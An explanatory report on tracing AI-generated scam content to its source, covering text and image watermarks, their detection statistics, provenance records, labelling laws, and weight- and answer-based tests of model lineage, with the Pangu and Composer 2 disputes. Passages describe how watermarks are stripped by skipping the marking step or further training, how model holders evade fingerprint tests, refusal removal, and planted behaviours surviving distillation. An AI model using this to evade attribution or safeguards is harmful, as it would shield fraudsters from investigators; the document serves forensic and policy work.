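Adding δ multiplies the odds of drawing a green word by e^δ. If the green words have a combined probability of 25%, a δ of 2 raises it to about 71%. The boost has little effect where only one word makes sense, which is why computer code is hard to watermark. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) tested this method on two models with a detector set to flag one unmarked text in a thousand. The detector caught more than 99% of the watermarked continuations of scientific papers, but only 41% to 49% of the watermarked Python code.

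The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the user's prompt. It works out which words were green at each position and counts how many of them the text contains. If G of the T words are green, it computes:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The term γT is the number of green words expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation, which is how far the count typically strays from that number by chance. If γ is 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 50 green words, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector finds 95, z is about 7.3. If each word were an independent draw, an unmarked text would score that high less than once in 100 billion times.

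Short texts give much weaker evidence because z grows with the square root of the length. A 30-word message with the same proportion of green words has a z of only about 2.8. Investigators can pool messages that they believe came from one source, and 100 such messages would give a z of about 28. They should count repeated phrases only once, since a copied sentence adds no new evidence, so pooling helps less when a gang sends nearly the same message to thousands of people.

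### Screening ten million texts

The false positive rate is the share of unrelated texts that a test wrongly flags. Even a rate of 1% produces many errors when most of the texts are unrelated. If a regulator screens ten million messages, of which 1,000 came from the watermarked model, a detector with that rate may catch all 1,000, but it will also wrongly flag about 100,000 others.

| False positive rate | Approximate z threshold | Unrelated messages flagged | Share of flagged messages that came from the model |
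|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 500,000 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2.3 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 10,000 | 9% |
| One in a million | 4.8 | 10 | 99% |

The 200-word text with a z-score of 7.3 would exceed even the strictest threshold, but the 30-word message would not. Mass screening therefore works only for fairly long texts with strong watermarks.

A fraud investigator who tests 50 messages from known victims should get fewer false matches. At a false positive rate of 1%, the chance of getting any is below 50%. But false matches become more likely again if the investigator does not know which model to suspect. Running one message through the detectors of 100 developers, each with a 1% false positive rate, would produce about one match on average even if none of their models wrote it.

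A detector's false positive rate applies only to the kind of text it was tested on. A detector calibrated on English news articles may make more mistakes on Korean text messages, so a court should ask what kinds of text the developer used in testing.

### Putting the watermark in the weights

Users of a closed model cannot turn the watermark off, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model runs the program that chooses each word and can avoid the watermark by using the model's original probabilities. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the developer of an open model must build the watermark into the weights so that ordinary use produces watermarked text.

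A developer can build a watermark into a model's weights through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The developer trains a copy to reproduce the probabilities of a model that uses the usual watermarking program, including its preference for green words. The copy then favours green words without the program, and the same detector works on its output. Other methods skip the training and add small, secret random changes to some of the weights. The detector then checks whether a text fits those changes better than would be expected by chance.

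Watermarking open models is difficult because people routinely modify them. They quantize the models (store the weights less precisely to save memory), prune them (delete less important weights), merge them with other models by averaging the weights, or train them further. Gloaguen and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested four existing watermarking methods and a variant of their own on Meta's Llama 2 7B. For each modified model, they generated 100 texts of 200 tokens and recorded how many the detector caught at a false positive rate of 5%.

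| State of the model | Distilled green-word watermark | Range across the methods tested |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 81–99% |
| Quantized | 98–99% | 76–100% |
| Pruned | 98–100% | 76–100% |
| Merged equally with the unmarked original | 50% | 15–93% |
| Briefly trained further on mathematics | 75% | 18–87% |
| Briefly trained further on general web text | 35% | 9–48% |

With 100 texts per test, a rate near 50% could be off by about ten percentage points, but the general pattern is still clear. Watermarks survived compression, but none of the methods survived every kind of change, and a detection rate of 9% is hardly better than the 5% expected by chance. Someone who modifies a model only to improve its maths could therefore weaken the watermark without knowing it exists.

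More watermarked training helps somewhat. In a smaller experiment on a GPT-2 model, the ETH group increased the watermark training from about 40 million tokens to about 9 billion. After a longer round of further training on web text, the detection rate was 79% to 84%, compared with 73% for the model with less watermark training. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and the same approach would cost far more on a large model.

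Another group at ETH, which included some of the same researchers, worked on making watermarks survive merging. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. At each training step, their method temporarily mixes the model with its unmarked original in random proportions and trains the model so that the mixture still produces watermarked text.

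They then trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on German and another on mathematics, and averaged the two models' weights. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught 72.5% of the German texts from the merged model, compared with 26% with ordinary distillation. On mathematics, the figures were 42% and 5%. But the new method gave little protection against further training alone: detection on German text had already dropped from 99% to 17% in the German version before the merge. The watermark fades fastest in the subject the model is retrained on, so a model retrained to write bank messages might lose it in the messages a fraud investigator needs to check.

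OpenStamp, the method of Bakshi and colleagues, changes only the last layer of the model, which turns its internal state into scores for each word. The layer contains 254 different lists of green words and chooses among them roughly by the meaning of the preceding text. A paraphrase has a similar meaning, so it tends to get a similar list. The researchers tested the method on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, at a false positive rate of 1%:

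- After quantization, the detector caught 100% of the texts from both models.
- After further training to follow instructions, it still caught at least 99.8% of news-style texts. On answers to instructions it caught 70% for Llama and 45% for Mistral.
- After another model had paraphrased the texts, it caught 91% for Llama and 79% for Mistral.

These are the best overall results of the three papers, though detection also declined when the researchers trained the models further on web text. OpenStamp also has drawbacks for an investigator because its detector compares how probable a text is under the watermarked model and under the unmarked original, which the developer has to keep secret. Anyone with both versions could work out the watermark. OpenStamp therefore cannot protect models whose original weights are already public, including those behind the billions of past downloads.

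The score also has no single false positive rate, because unmarked texts from different sources typically score differently. Bakshi and colleagues tried replacing it with a plain count of green words, which gives a z like the one above. With that count, detection at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 100% to 51%. A developer may therefore have to choose between a detector that catches more watermarked texts and one whose error rate is easier to defend in court.

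None of the three papers tested the removal of a model's refusals, which is the modification in the hypothetical case. If the developer cooperated, Country D could measure its effect by downloading the uploader's version, generating several thousand messages and counting how many the detector still recognises. The UK AI Security Institute compares tracing techniques for open models to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which remains useful even though criminals can avoid leaving prints.

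Even a strong match identifies only the model, or a derivative that kept the watermark, and an attacker could have chosen that model to shift blame to someone else.

### What a signed provenance record proves

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others set up in 2021. A camera, editing program or image generator that follows the standard attaches a record called a manifest to each file. The manifest can record which tool made the file, when, and whether AI was involved. It also contains a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that would come out differently if anyone altered the file. The toolmaker signs the manifest with a private cryptographic key and includes a certificate that identifies the key's owner.

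To check the record, a program recomputes the hash, verifies the signature with the matching public key and looks up who issued the certificate. If these checks pass, someone with the private key signed those statements about that file, and nobody has changed the signed material since. The statements may still be false or misleading. For example, a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a computer screen displaying a fake picture.

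The value of a signature also depends on how well its owner protects the key. A company that generates images on its own servers can keep the key there. A program on a user's computer may have to include the key, which a skilled user could extract and use to sign other files. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires signatories to keep their keys confidential except where the setting does not permit it, such as in local deployment.

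A missing provenance record hardly changes the odds that a picture is fake, because real and fake pictures both commonly lack one. Many cameras and programs never create a record, social media and messaging services often strip it from uploaded files, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. A fraudster who runs an open model can also use software that attaches no record. Plain text in a chat message cannot carry a record, although a PDF can.

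Provenance records are more helpful for proving that something is genuine. A bank in country D could sign its own documents and videos without cooperation from the gang or the developer. Customers would still have to check for the signature and be suspicious when it was missing.

### Images, audio and video

Images have more room for a watermark than text does. A one-megapixel colour image consists of about three million numbers, and a program can change many of them slightly without visible effect. The watermark can therefore carry a short message, such as a code for the developer, repeated across the picture so that part of it survives cropping.

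Open image models have the same weakness as open text models. When Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, the program released with it added a watermark after the model had produced the picture, and users could run the model without that step. In 2023 Pierre Fernandez and colleagues at Meta and the French institute Inria published Stable Signature, which trains the watermark into the part of the model that produces the final pixels. They reported detecting more than 90% of images cropped to a tenth of their area, with a false positive rate below one in a million, which is low enough for mass screening. Other researchers later showed that further training of the model can remove this watermark too.

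Meta researchers published AudioSeal, a watermarking method for speech, in 2024. Its detector can indicate which parts of a recording carry the watermark, which would help if someone had spliced a few cloned sentences into a real phone call. But a separate program adds the watermark after the voice model generates the speech, so the user of an open model can skip that step.

A fake video may combine pictures from one model, a voice from another and a script from a third. Investigators should test the picture and the soundtrack separately, because a watermark in one does not identify the source of the other.

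### Who holds the detection key

Detecting a watermark normally requires the developer's secret key or, with OpenStamp, its unpublished weights. Developers have good reason not to share them, because someone with the key can forge the watermark or edit a text until the detector no longer finds the watermark. The usual solution is for the developer to run the detector on its own servers and let outsiders submit content.

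Companies that sign the EU code must give police, regulators, journalists and researchers free and unlimited use of their detectors. They may restrict the detection of watermarks in plain text to verified experts, because the results are less reliable. A user can download a signed result that contains a hash of the content, the time and an identifier for the detector, which would make it easier to show a court what the detector examined. A company that shuts down its own detector without replacing it must give it to the authorities, so that they can still check older content.

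A foreign developer that has not signed the code can ignore country D's request. Investigators could then ask its home state for legal assistance or work without the key. Since the weights are public, they can generate as much text as they like and look for an unnatural preference for certain words. Bakshi and colleagues note that researchers can reconstruct a watermark that always uses the same green list. OpenStamp switches between lists partly to prevent this. Investigators would also need to test an improvised detector on unrelated texts before anyone could rely on its error rate.

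Investigators can also compare how probable a message is under the published model and under several others. This needs no key, but closely related models give similar probabilities, and someone may have modified the published model since its release. Detectors that look for typical features of AI output don't need a watermark, but in 2026 Bontcheva and colleagues judged them too immature to meet the EU's legal requirements. If investigators obtain a copy of the suspect model, they can look for fingerprints, measurable properties that indicate which models it was derived from.

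A developer that does cooperate may have an interest in reporting no match. Country D can test the developer's answer by mixing the gang's messages with similar ones from the published model and others written by people, without saying which are which. If the detector flags the model's test messages but not the human ones, its result for the gang's messages is more credible. Country D could also require developers to deposit a working detector with a regulator before they sell services there, although a developer that only publishes weights abroad might never agree to this.

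### What the labelling laws require

The EU, China and California all require some AI content to carry hidden marks, but their laws mostly apply to companies that offer a finished product or service.

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. According to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that reached the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Companies that breach the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

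The code of practice sets out one way to comply. It requires both a signed record and a watermark for most image, audio, video and document files. Plain text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), so many scam messages would be too short to require one. The signed record has to state whether AI generated or altered the content. The code encourages companies to add the name of the system and its provider, which an investigator would most like to know, but doesn't require it.

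Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories to the code's section on marking. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu are not on the list. A company that has not signed must still obey Article 50 and show in some other way that it complies.

The AI Act can reach companies outside the EU if they place a system on the EU market or if people in the EU use its output. Its open-source exemption does not cover Article 50. Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems to mark their systems' output. Weights on their own are a model, which becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A foreign developer that offers a chat app in the EU must therefore mark the app's output. A developer that only publishes weights probably has no such duty, but a company that builds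 an app from those weights does.

JD Supra's article *EU AI Act* reports that the first draft of the code suggested open-weight models should carry marks encoded in their weights during training. The final code only encourages model developers to add a model-level watermark. It also requires signatories to forbid users from removing signed records, but developers of open-source models only have to advise against it in their documentation.

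The Commission has also written guidelines on Article 50, which McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* (2026) describes as non-binding. They discuss the territorial reach of the duties and the position of open-source providers, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). The Commission approved the text on 20 July, but stated in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that the guidelines would apply only once they were formally adopted in all EU languages.

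China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on content that might mislead the public and hidden information in the file, including the provider's name or code and a reference number. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. Online platforms must check for the hidden information and warn users about content that appears to be synthetic. The Measures forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

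These rules build on earlier Chinese regulations for online services. The main regulation on generative AI covers services offered to the public in mainland China. Alibaba has to label what its Qwen chatbot produces for users there, but the Measures do not appear to require it to build a watermark into weights that someone downloads and runs in Brazil. A victim state therefore cannot assume that text from a Chinese open model carries a mark just because China has a strict labelling law.

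California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, and an amendment in October 2025 delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. The Act covers systems with more than a million monthly users that are publicly accessible in California, wherever the provider is based. Providers must offer a free detection tool. They must also put hidden information, including the provider's name and the system's name and version, in images, video and audio. This requirement does not cover text, so it would not have helped with the messages in country D.

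A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company by contract to keep the marking function. The provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has disabled the function. This rule suits a business contract, but revoking a licence does not delete a copy that has already been downloaded.

From 1 January 2027, the 2025 amendment also bars websites that offer model weights or source code for download to Californians from knowingly providing a generative AI system that fails to add the required hidden information. This could affect foreign models on American hosting sites even if their developers have no presence in California. The rule probably excludes text-only models, since the Act requires hidden information only in images, video and audio. It is unclear how the rule will apply to bare weights, which cannot attach a signed record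 without additional software.

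## Testing whether one model was built from another

Investigators who have a copy of a suspect model can compare its weights with those of published models. If they can only send it questions, they can compare its answers with the published models' answers. Neither kind of test needs a watermark, so both work on models whose developers never planned for an investigation.

In the hypothetical case, a test could show that the file on the site in country B came from country A's model. It could also show that a company selling a model as its own work had built it from someone else's.

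### What counts as descent

One model descends from another if its developer started from the other's weights or trained it to imitate the other's output. Fine-tuning (further training), quantization, pruning and merging all produce descendants, though a merged model has several parents. So does upcycling, in which a developer copies a model's weights into a larger model and trains the result further. A distilled model also descends from the model it imitates, though it may contain none of that model's weights.

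Specialists disagree about when one model counts as descended from another. Cisco, the American networking and security company, noticed that two reviewers could have defensible reasons for calling the same pair of models "related" and "independent", so it wrote a definition. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) summarises that definition, under which formal distillation counts as descent but training on text that another model wrote does not count by itself.

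DeepSeek's R1 distillations show how small that distinction is. DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models on text generated by R1. The resulting models clearly descend from Qwen or Llama, because they started from those models' weights. Their link to R1 might not count under Cisco's definition, even though DeepSeek put "Distill" in their names.

Unrelated models can also resemble each other. According to Cisco, models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral share the same basic building blocks. StableLM and Pythia, two independently trained model families, use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Models trained on much the same web pages may give similar answers, including the same mistakes. A useful test has to distinguish these similarities from those that arise because one model was built from another.

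### Comparing the weights

A number-by-number comparison of two files can miss a copy, because someone can rearrange a model's weights without changing what it does. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, describe a test called MDIR that looks for such rearrangements. It starts with the embedding table, which represents each token in the vocabulary as a row of n numbers:

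1. Take the embedding tables of both models and keep the rows for tokens that both models use.
2. Calculate the rotation that best lines up one table with the other.
3. Find the reordering of columns that comes closest to this rotation, and give the match a score, c. Two identical models score n.
4. Estimate the probability p that two unrelated models would score at least that high:

p ≈ n! × e^(−c²/2)

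The term n! is the number of possible reorderings. It corrects for the test picking the reordering that matched best, since the best of many random matches can look strong.

The method works because training changes a model's weights only in ways that affect its errors. Rotating all of the model's internal coordinates together would not change its output, so training tends not to do it. A model built from another therefore keeps roughly the same orientation as its parent, while a model trained from different random starting weights has an unrelated one.

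Zhang and Goldstein tried the test on a small Qwen model with an n of 896. They discarded its embedding table, gave it a different tokenizer and trained it on about 12 billion tokens. The score was then 325.9, which gives a p of about 10^−20,806. After only 1.6 billion tokens, the score had been 94.5 and the test found nothing, because for a model of this size the formula gives a p below 1 only when the score, c, exceeds about 102.

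A p-value that small rules out coincidence, but the score is the same in both directions, so it does not indicate which model came first or whether both were built from a third. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that MDIR cannot yet reconstruct a family tree of models.

They also checked whether shared training data could produce a false match. They trained four small models, using two sets of random starting weights and two datasets. The test matched the models that had the same starting weights and found no significant link between models that shared only their data.

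On LeaFBench, a public collection of related and unrelated models, MDIR identified every related pair at a false positive rate of 1%. Four older tests that also need access to the weights identified between 37% and 99% of them. When Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to two models, the models became nearly useless before MDIR failed to identify them. At one noise level, both models did little better than guessing on a multiple-choice exam, but MDIR's score was still above 99% of its maximum. Zhang and Goldstein concede that some combinations of changes might escape detection.

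Even a small police laboratory could afford such tests. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reported that Cisco had released a free program, the Model Provenance Kit, which combines five measurements of a model's weights into one score. It runs on an ordinary processor and can search a database of about 150 known base models. When Cisco tested it on 111 pairs of models, it got four wrong. The errors involved models that had been drastically shrunk through distillation or given a completely new vocabulary. The kit may therefore miss some distilled models that count as descendants under Cisco's own definition.

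### Comparing the answers

A company that rents out a model does not normally let outsiders see its weights. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a paper on identifying models through queries, describes a significant performance gap between tests that use the weights and tests that use only the model's answers.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *STEMMA*, narrow that gap with a multiple-choice quiz. The investigator needs full access to the known model but only has to ask the suspect questions. The test has four steps:

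1. Put 3,000 exam questions to the known model, changing the order of the options each time.
2. Keep questions that it gets wrong in the same way, and confidently, whatever the order.
3. Drop those on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake, and keep the best 40.
4. Put the 40 questions to the suspect, each in four different orders, and count how often it chooses the known model's answer.

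The test relies on wrong answers because two good models will often agree on the right one. In one example, a descendant of a Qwen model gave the same answer as the original on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while an unrelated model did so on 10. On 40 randomly chosen questions, the descendant matched the original on 32 and the unrelated model matched it on 21.

The Oxford researchers tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 published models, including fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled ones. It caught 87.8% of the related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. In a separate test, where they changed the suspect model's settings or hidden instructions, it caught 93.5%. However, 1% of the first test's 672 unrelated pairs is only six or seven false matches, and many pairs involved the same models, so the true rate could easily be two or three times higher on other models.

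*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, a test that uses about 300 prompts constructed so that a known model only slightly prefers one word to another. If the suspect model shares these small preferences far more often than unrelated models do, it probably descends from the known one. The test is easier when the service reveals the probability of each word. Otherwise the investigator has to send each prompt about 100 times and count the words, for a total of about 30,000 queries.

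Hu and colleagues tried this on 463 further-trained and 230 quantized versions of five models. Using only text answers, they identified 87% to 96% of the further-trained versions and 81% to 98% of the quantized ones, depending on the original model. The false positive rate never exceeded 1.5%. The versions they missed had often lost much of their general ability.

But in Stemma's benchmark, LLMPrint caught only 7.1% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. Researchers may not get the best results from a rival's method, and the benchmark was harder because it included merged and distilled models and several similar Qwen families, and because many suspect models received their questions in a different format from the known model. When all models received the same format, another older method ranked the pairs slightly better overall than Stemma did. These error rates, like those of watermark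 detectors, apply only under conditions similar to the test's.

Similar answers are weak evidence that one model was built from another, because models trained on the same data can also answer alike. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models 250 unfinished prompts and recorded the 20 tokens each model considered most likely to come next. To compare two models, they divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one. Models with no known relationship averaged 0.22, and models fine-tuned from a known base averaged 0.39 with that base. But models that shared only training data, and no weights, averaged 0.48.

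The two higher averages come from just three pairs each, but the effect of shared data is probably real because it also appeared in models from other organisations, including one with a different tokenizer. A high score could mean that a developer copied a model or merely that it downloaded the same public dataset.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether TokenPrint could pick out the parents of five DeepSeek R1 distillations from 33 candidates. The true parent ranked first once and second four times. When they removed the true parents, a model from the same developer still ranked first each time. Ranking first therefore does not prove that a candidate is the parent, or even that the parent is on the list.

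Quantization changed the fingerprints only moderately. Two models stored at four bits per weight scored 0.82 and 0.85 against their originals, and one stored at eight bits scored 0.92. The highest score between any two different models was 0.81, for a Qwen model and its fine-tuned version, which leaves only a small margin for distinguishing a four-bit copy from a different model.

### When the holder hides a model's origin

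Most published error rates are for cases where nobody is trying to beat the test. Hu and colleagues also tested LLMPrint against model holders who were trying to avoid detection. Holders who knew the exact prompts and word pairs could escape detection completely. Those who knew the method but not the word pairs had much less success. When holders knew only the general idea, LLMPrint still recognised nearly all the models.

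Investigators therefore have a reason to keep their questions secret until they finish testing. They cannot keep the questions secret forever, because a defendant will want to see how the accuser got the result, so investigators may need new ones for the next case.

Stemma's creators did not test deliberate evasion, and they warn against using its score as the sole basis for attribution. The test also works only if the suspect model answers its exam questions. If the gang in the hypothetical case were still sending messages, police could pose as a victim and ask them, but a model instructed to impersonate a bank might refuse to answer, and a human gang member might notice. The messages victims already have cannot be used for the test because none of them answers its questions.

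### The chance that a flagged model is related

Suppose a regulator wants to find unlabelled descendants of a dangerous model. It tests 1,000 suspected models, of which 2% are descendants. The test detects 90% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of other models.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descendants | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other models | about 10 | about 970 | 980 |

Of the roughly 28 flagged models, 18 are descendants, so a flagged model has about a 65% chance of being one. That might be just enough to prove descent in an English civil court, but it would be a poor basis for shutting down a business, since about one in three flagged companies would be innocent.

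The same result is much more conclusive if investigators already had good reason for suspicion. If leaked emails had put the chance of descent at 50% before the test, a match would raise it to about 99%. A second test also helps if it is prone to different errors. Two answer-based tests might both give a false match because the models share training data, so comparing the weights would be a better second test.

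False matches become more likely when an investigator compares one suspect model with many possible parents. With a 1% false positive rate and 50 unrelated candidates, the chance of at least one false match is about 39% if the errors are independent. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to control this in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* by testing the candidates together. Their method checks whether any candidate is closer to the suspect than chance would explain. If so, it moves the closest one to a list of probable ancestors and repeats the test on the rest until none stands out.

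The researchers used 455 models from Hugging Face, none with more than 3 billion parameters. When they hid two true ancestors among 50 candidates, their method's list included both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 names. Older methods that test one candidate at a time became less accurate as the pool grew because false matches accumulated.

The guarantee only limits the chance of leaving out a true ancestor that was among the candidates, and it holds only approximately unless the number of prompts is very large. The main experiments used 100,000 prompts, which a commercial service might block. The guarantee does not rule out wrong entries on the list, such as a close relative of the true parent, which may belong to a different company.

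### NVIDIA's Nemotron models and the meaning of "foreign"

Many models have ancestors in more than one country. In August 2026, Cisco and VAIL, another American company that makes fingerprints for AI models, published a study of NVIDIA's Nemotron family. NVIDIA is American, but according to its documentation, it built some Nemotron models on Alibaba's Qwen weights. It built others on Meta's Llama or on weights it had trained itself. Chang and colleagues tested whether the models' fingerprints reflected these differences.

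Cisco compared the weights of 184 models, and VAIL compared the behaviour of 1,159. For each Nemotron model, they found the closest other models in the catalogue (15 for Cisco and 100 for VAIL) and calculated the share that were Qwen models. They then divided this by the Qwen share of the whole catalogue, which was 12.0% for Cisco and 14.9% for VAIL. A result above 1, which they call enrichment, means that Qwen models made up a larger share of the closest models than of the whole catalogue. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where the study reported them.

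| Nemotron models | Qwen share of closest models, Cisco | Enrichment, Cisco | Qwen share of closest models, VAIL | Enrichment, VAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15.3% | 1.27 (0.99–1.56) | 21.7% | 1.46 (1.15–1.76) |
| Built on Qwen weights | 20.9% | 1.74 (1.46–2.02) | 28.1% | 1.89 (1.53–2.24) |
| Built on NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 0.99 | 20.4% | 1.37 |
| Built on Llama weights | 0% | 0 | 3.9% | 0.26 |

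Both methods rank the groups in the order that NVIDIA's documents suggest. Cisco's interval for the whole family just includes 1, so that result is compatible with no enrichment. VAIL also found that models built on NVIDIA's own weights behaved somewhat like Qwen. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to write training data, which might explain this, but Chang and colleagues say they cannot rule out differences between the catalogues or methods.

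These averages are not reliable evidence about any single model. In Cisco's catalogue, the Qwen share ranged from 7% to 33% both for the models built on Qwen weights and for those built on NVIDIA's own. VAIL found at least one Qwen-based model with no Qwen models among its 100 closest. According to the study, similarity alone does not prove descent, both catalogues are hand-picked, many of the models are close variants of each other, and public documentation may be wrong.

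Cisco sells AI security products and VAIL develops fingerprinting technology, so both gain if customers decide that a country label is not enough. Their main argument is still sound, and it depends little on the fingerprints. NVIDIA built AceReason-Nemotron-7B from a DeepSeek distillation, which was itself built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B. An American victim might call the model domestic because NVIDIA published it, or Chinese because its weights derive from Chinese models, while all three developers are foreign to a victim in India.

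Which answer is useful depends on why someone is asking:

| Question | What the investigator needs to know |
|---|---|
| Whom can a court summon or a government sanction? | Who published the model, and where that company is based |
| Could the model have inherited a flaw or planted behaviour? | Whose weights and training data went into it, and how it behaves in tests |
| Can anyone abroad read the prompts or switch the model off? | Who hosts and updates it |

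Chang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which planted behaviours survived further training or passed from one model to another through distillation. A model released under a new publisher's name may therefore still have flaws from the models it was built from. Showing that it was built from a flawed model does not prove that it has the same flaw, so someone has to test for that flaw.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

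On 30 June 2025, the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had built the model by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple test. Each layer of a language model contains four main sets of attention weights, which help the model relate different parts of a text. The test measures how widely the values in each set vary at each layer, then calculates the correlation between two models' results, where 1 is a perfect match. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927. Most other pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although models within the Qwen family reached about 0.9.

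The method has some support. Yoon and colleagues showed that the curves persisted through a known case of upcycling, in which Alibaba enlarged one of its own models. On LeaFBench, the same test identified 99.2% of related pairs at a false positive rate of 1%. But Zhang and Goldstein note that LeaFBench lacks models enlarged from smaller ones, the kind HonestAGI accused Huawei of making. The accusation rested on a comparison of twelve models, which form only 66 pairs, too few to establish a false positive rate of 1%.

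Huawei's published code also contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to Zhang (2025), writing for the business news site TMTPost. This suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code. But the code that runs a model is separate from its weights, so a company can reuse the code and still train its own model.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July. The lab said it had trained Pangu independently and had not started from another company's model, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). But it also said it had used other open-source code under the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, The Decoder reported, though archived copies remain.

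The evidence justifies suspicion but does not prove that Huawei built Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu in a later comparison of 25 models and still listed it among models "of unclear origin". Proof of descent would not necessarily show that Huawei broke the law, because Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others modify and republish it if they keep the required notices. The more serious charge was that Huawei had misrepresented how it made Pangu.

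### Cursor's Composer 2 and Moonshot's Kimi

eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor executives acknowledged building Composer 2, the coding model that an independent developer recognised as based on a Moonshot model, by training Kimi K2.5 further. The launch material had presented Composer 2 as Cursor's own new model without mentioning Kimi, an omission that co-founder Aman Sanger called "a miss". Moonshot confirmed the account and said that Cursor had used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

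Cursor disclosed its model's origin late, but nobody has shown that it took the original model without permission. Its admission is better evidence than a fingerprint would have been, because both companies knew the facts and their accounts agreed. The admission also addresses whether the original developer had consented, which a fingerprint cannot detect.

Cursor has since begun training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Comparing weights should show no link between such a model and Kimi. If Cursor trained it partly on text generated by Composer 2, some of Kimi's influence might remain, and whether that counted as descent would depend on how descent is defined.

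### What a court would need beyond a fingerprint

*SELF*, a 2025 paper on another weight-based test, argues that forensic verification requires authorised access to both models' weights. In the Pangu dispute, anyone could download both models, but that did not settle the matter. Outsiders still lacked Huawei's training records.

A developer's training records could show directly whether its model was built from another. A developer that trains a model from scratch normally saves copies, called checkpoints, during training. The earliest should contain nearly random numbers, and later ones should show the model gradually improving. If the first checkpoint already matches someone else's finished model, the developer started from that model. Computing bills, internal messages and testimony from engineers can show whether the checkpoints are genuine. A developer that did train its model from scratch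 can use the same evidence to show that it did.

Cisco's definition of descent also demands more than similarity. It accepts official documentation that names the parent and the method, verification of checkpoints, or an analysis by an authoritative third party. A court is not bound by a company's definition, but it would probably want similar evidence, along with the following:

- Authenticated copies of both models, with a hash of each file, so that everyone tests the same thing.
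- The test's error rate on models like the disputed ones, including unrelated models with the same design, tokenizer and training data.
- A repeat of the test by an expert whom neither side employs.
- Release dates or other evidence of which model came first, and a check for a common ancestor.
- If the suspect is an online service, proof that it was running the same model when the harm occurred.

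American federal judges can consider a method's known error rate, whether other experts have reviewed it and whether specialists generally accept it. HonestAGI's analysis would have been weak on all three. The lawyers might also have had trouble finding a witness to defend it, because the paper lists six names with no university or employer, only the group's name and an email address.

Country D is in a better position with the file from the hosting site because it can download both models, record their hashes and have two laboratories compare the weights. The uploader removed the refusals but probably left most of the weights nearly unchanged. The comparison should therefore give overwhelming evidence that one model was built from the other, but it would not connect the file to the gang.

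## Showing that the model caused the harm

Even if investigators prove which model a gang used, the victims might have lost their money without it. Fraud and hacking are much older than language models, and the gang could have written its messages by hand or used another model. A court hearing a claim for damages normally asks whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct, a question lawyers call factual causation. If it would have, the claim usually fails, however careless the developer was. Whether a criminal's own act relieves the developer of legal responsibility is a separate question.

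### The uplift calculation

Suppose that 12% of a gang's attacks succeed with a certain model and that 3% would have succeeded without any AI. Out of 100 attacks, 12 succeed, and three of those would have succeeded anyway. The model therefore accounts for nine of the 12 successes, or 75%. In general:

share attributable to the model = (success rate with it − success rate without it) ÷ success rate with it

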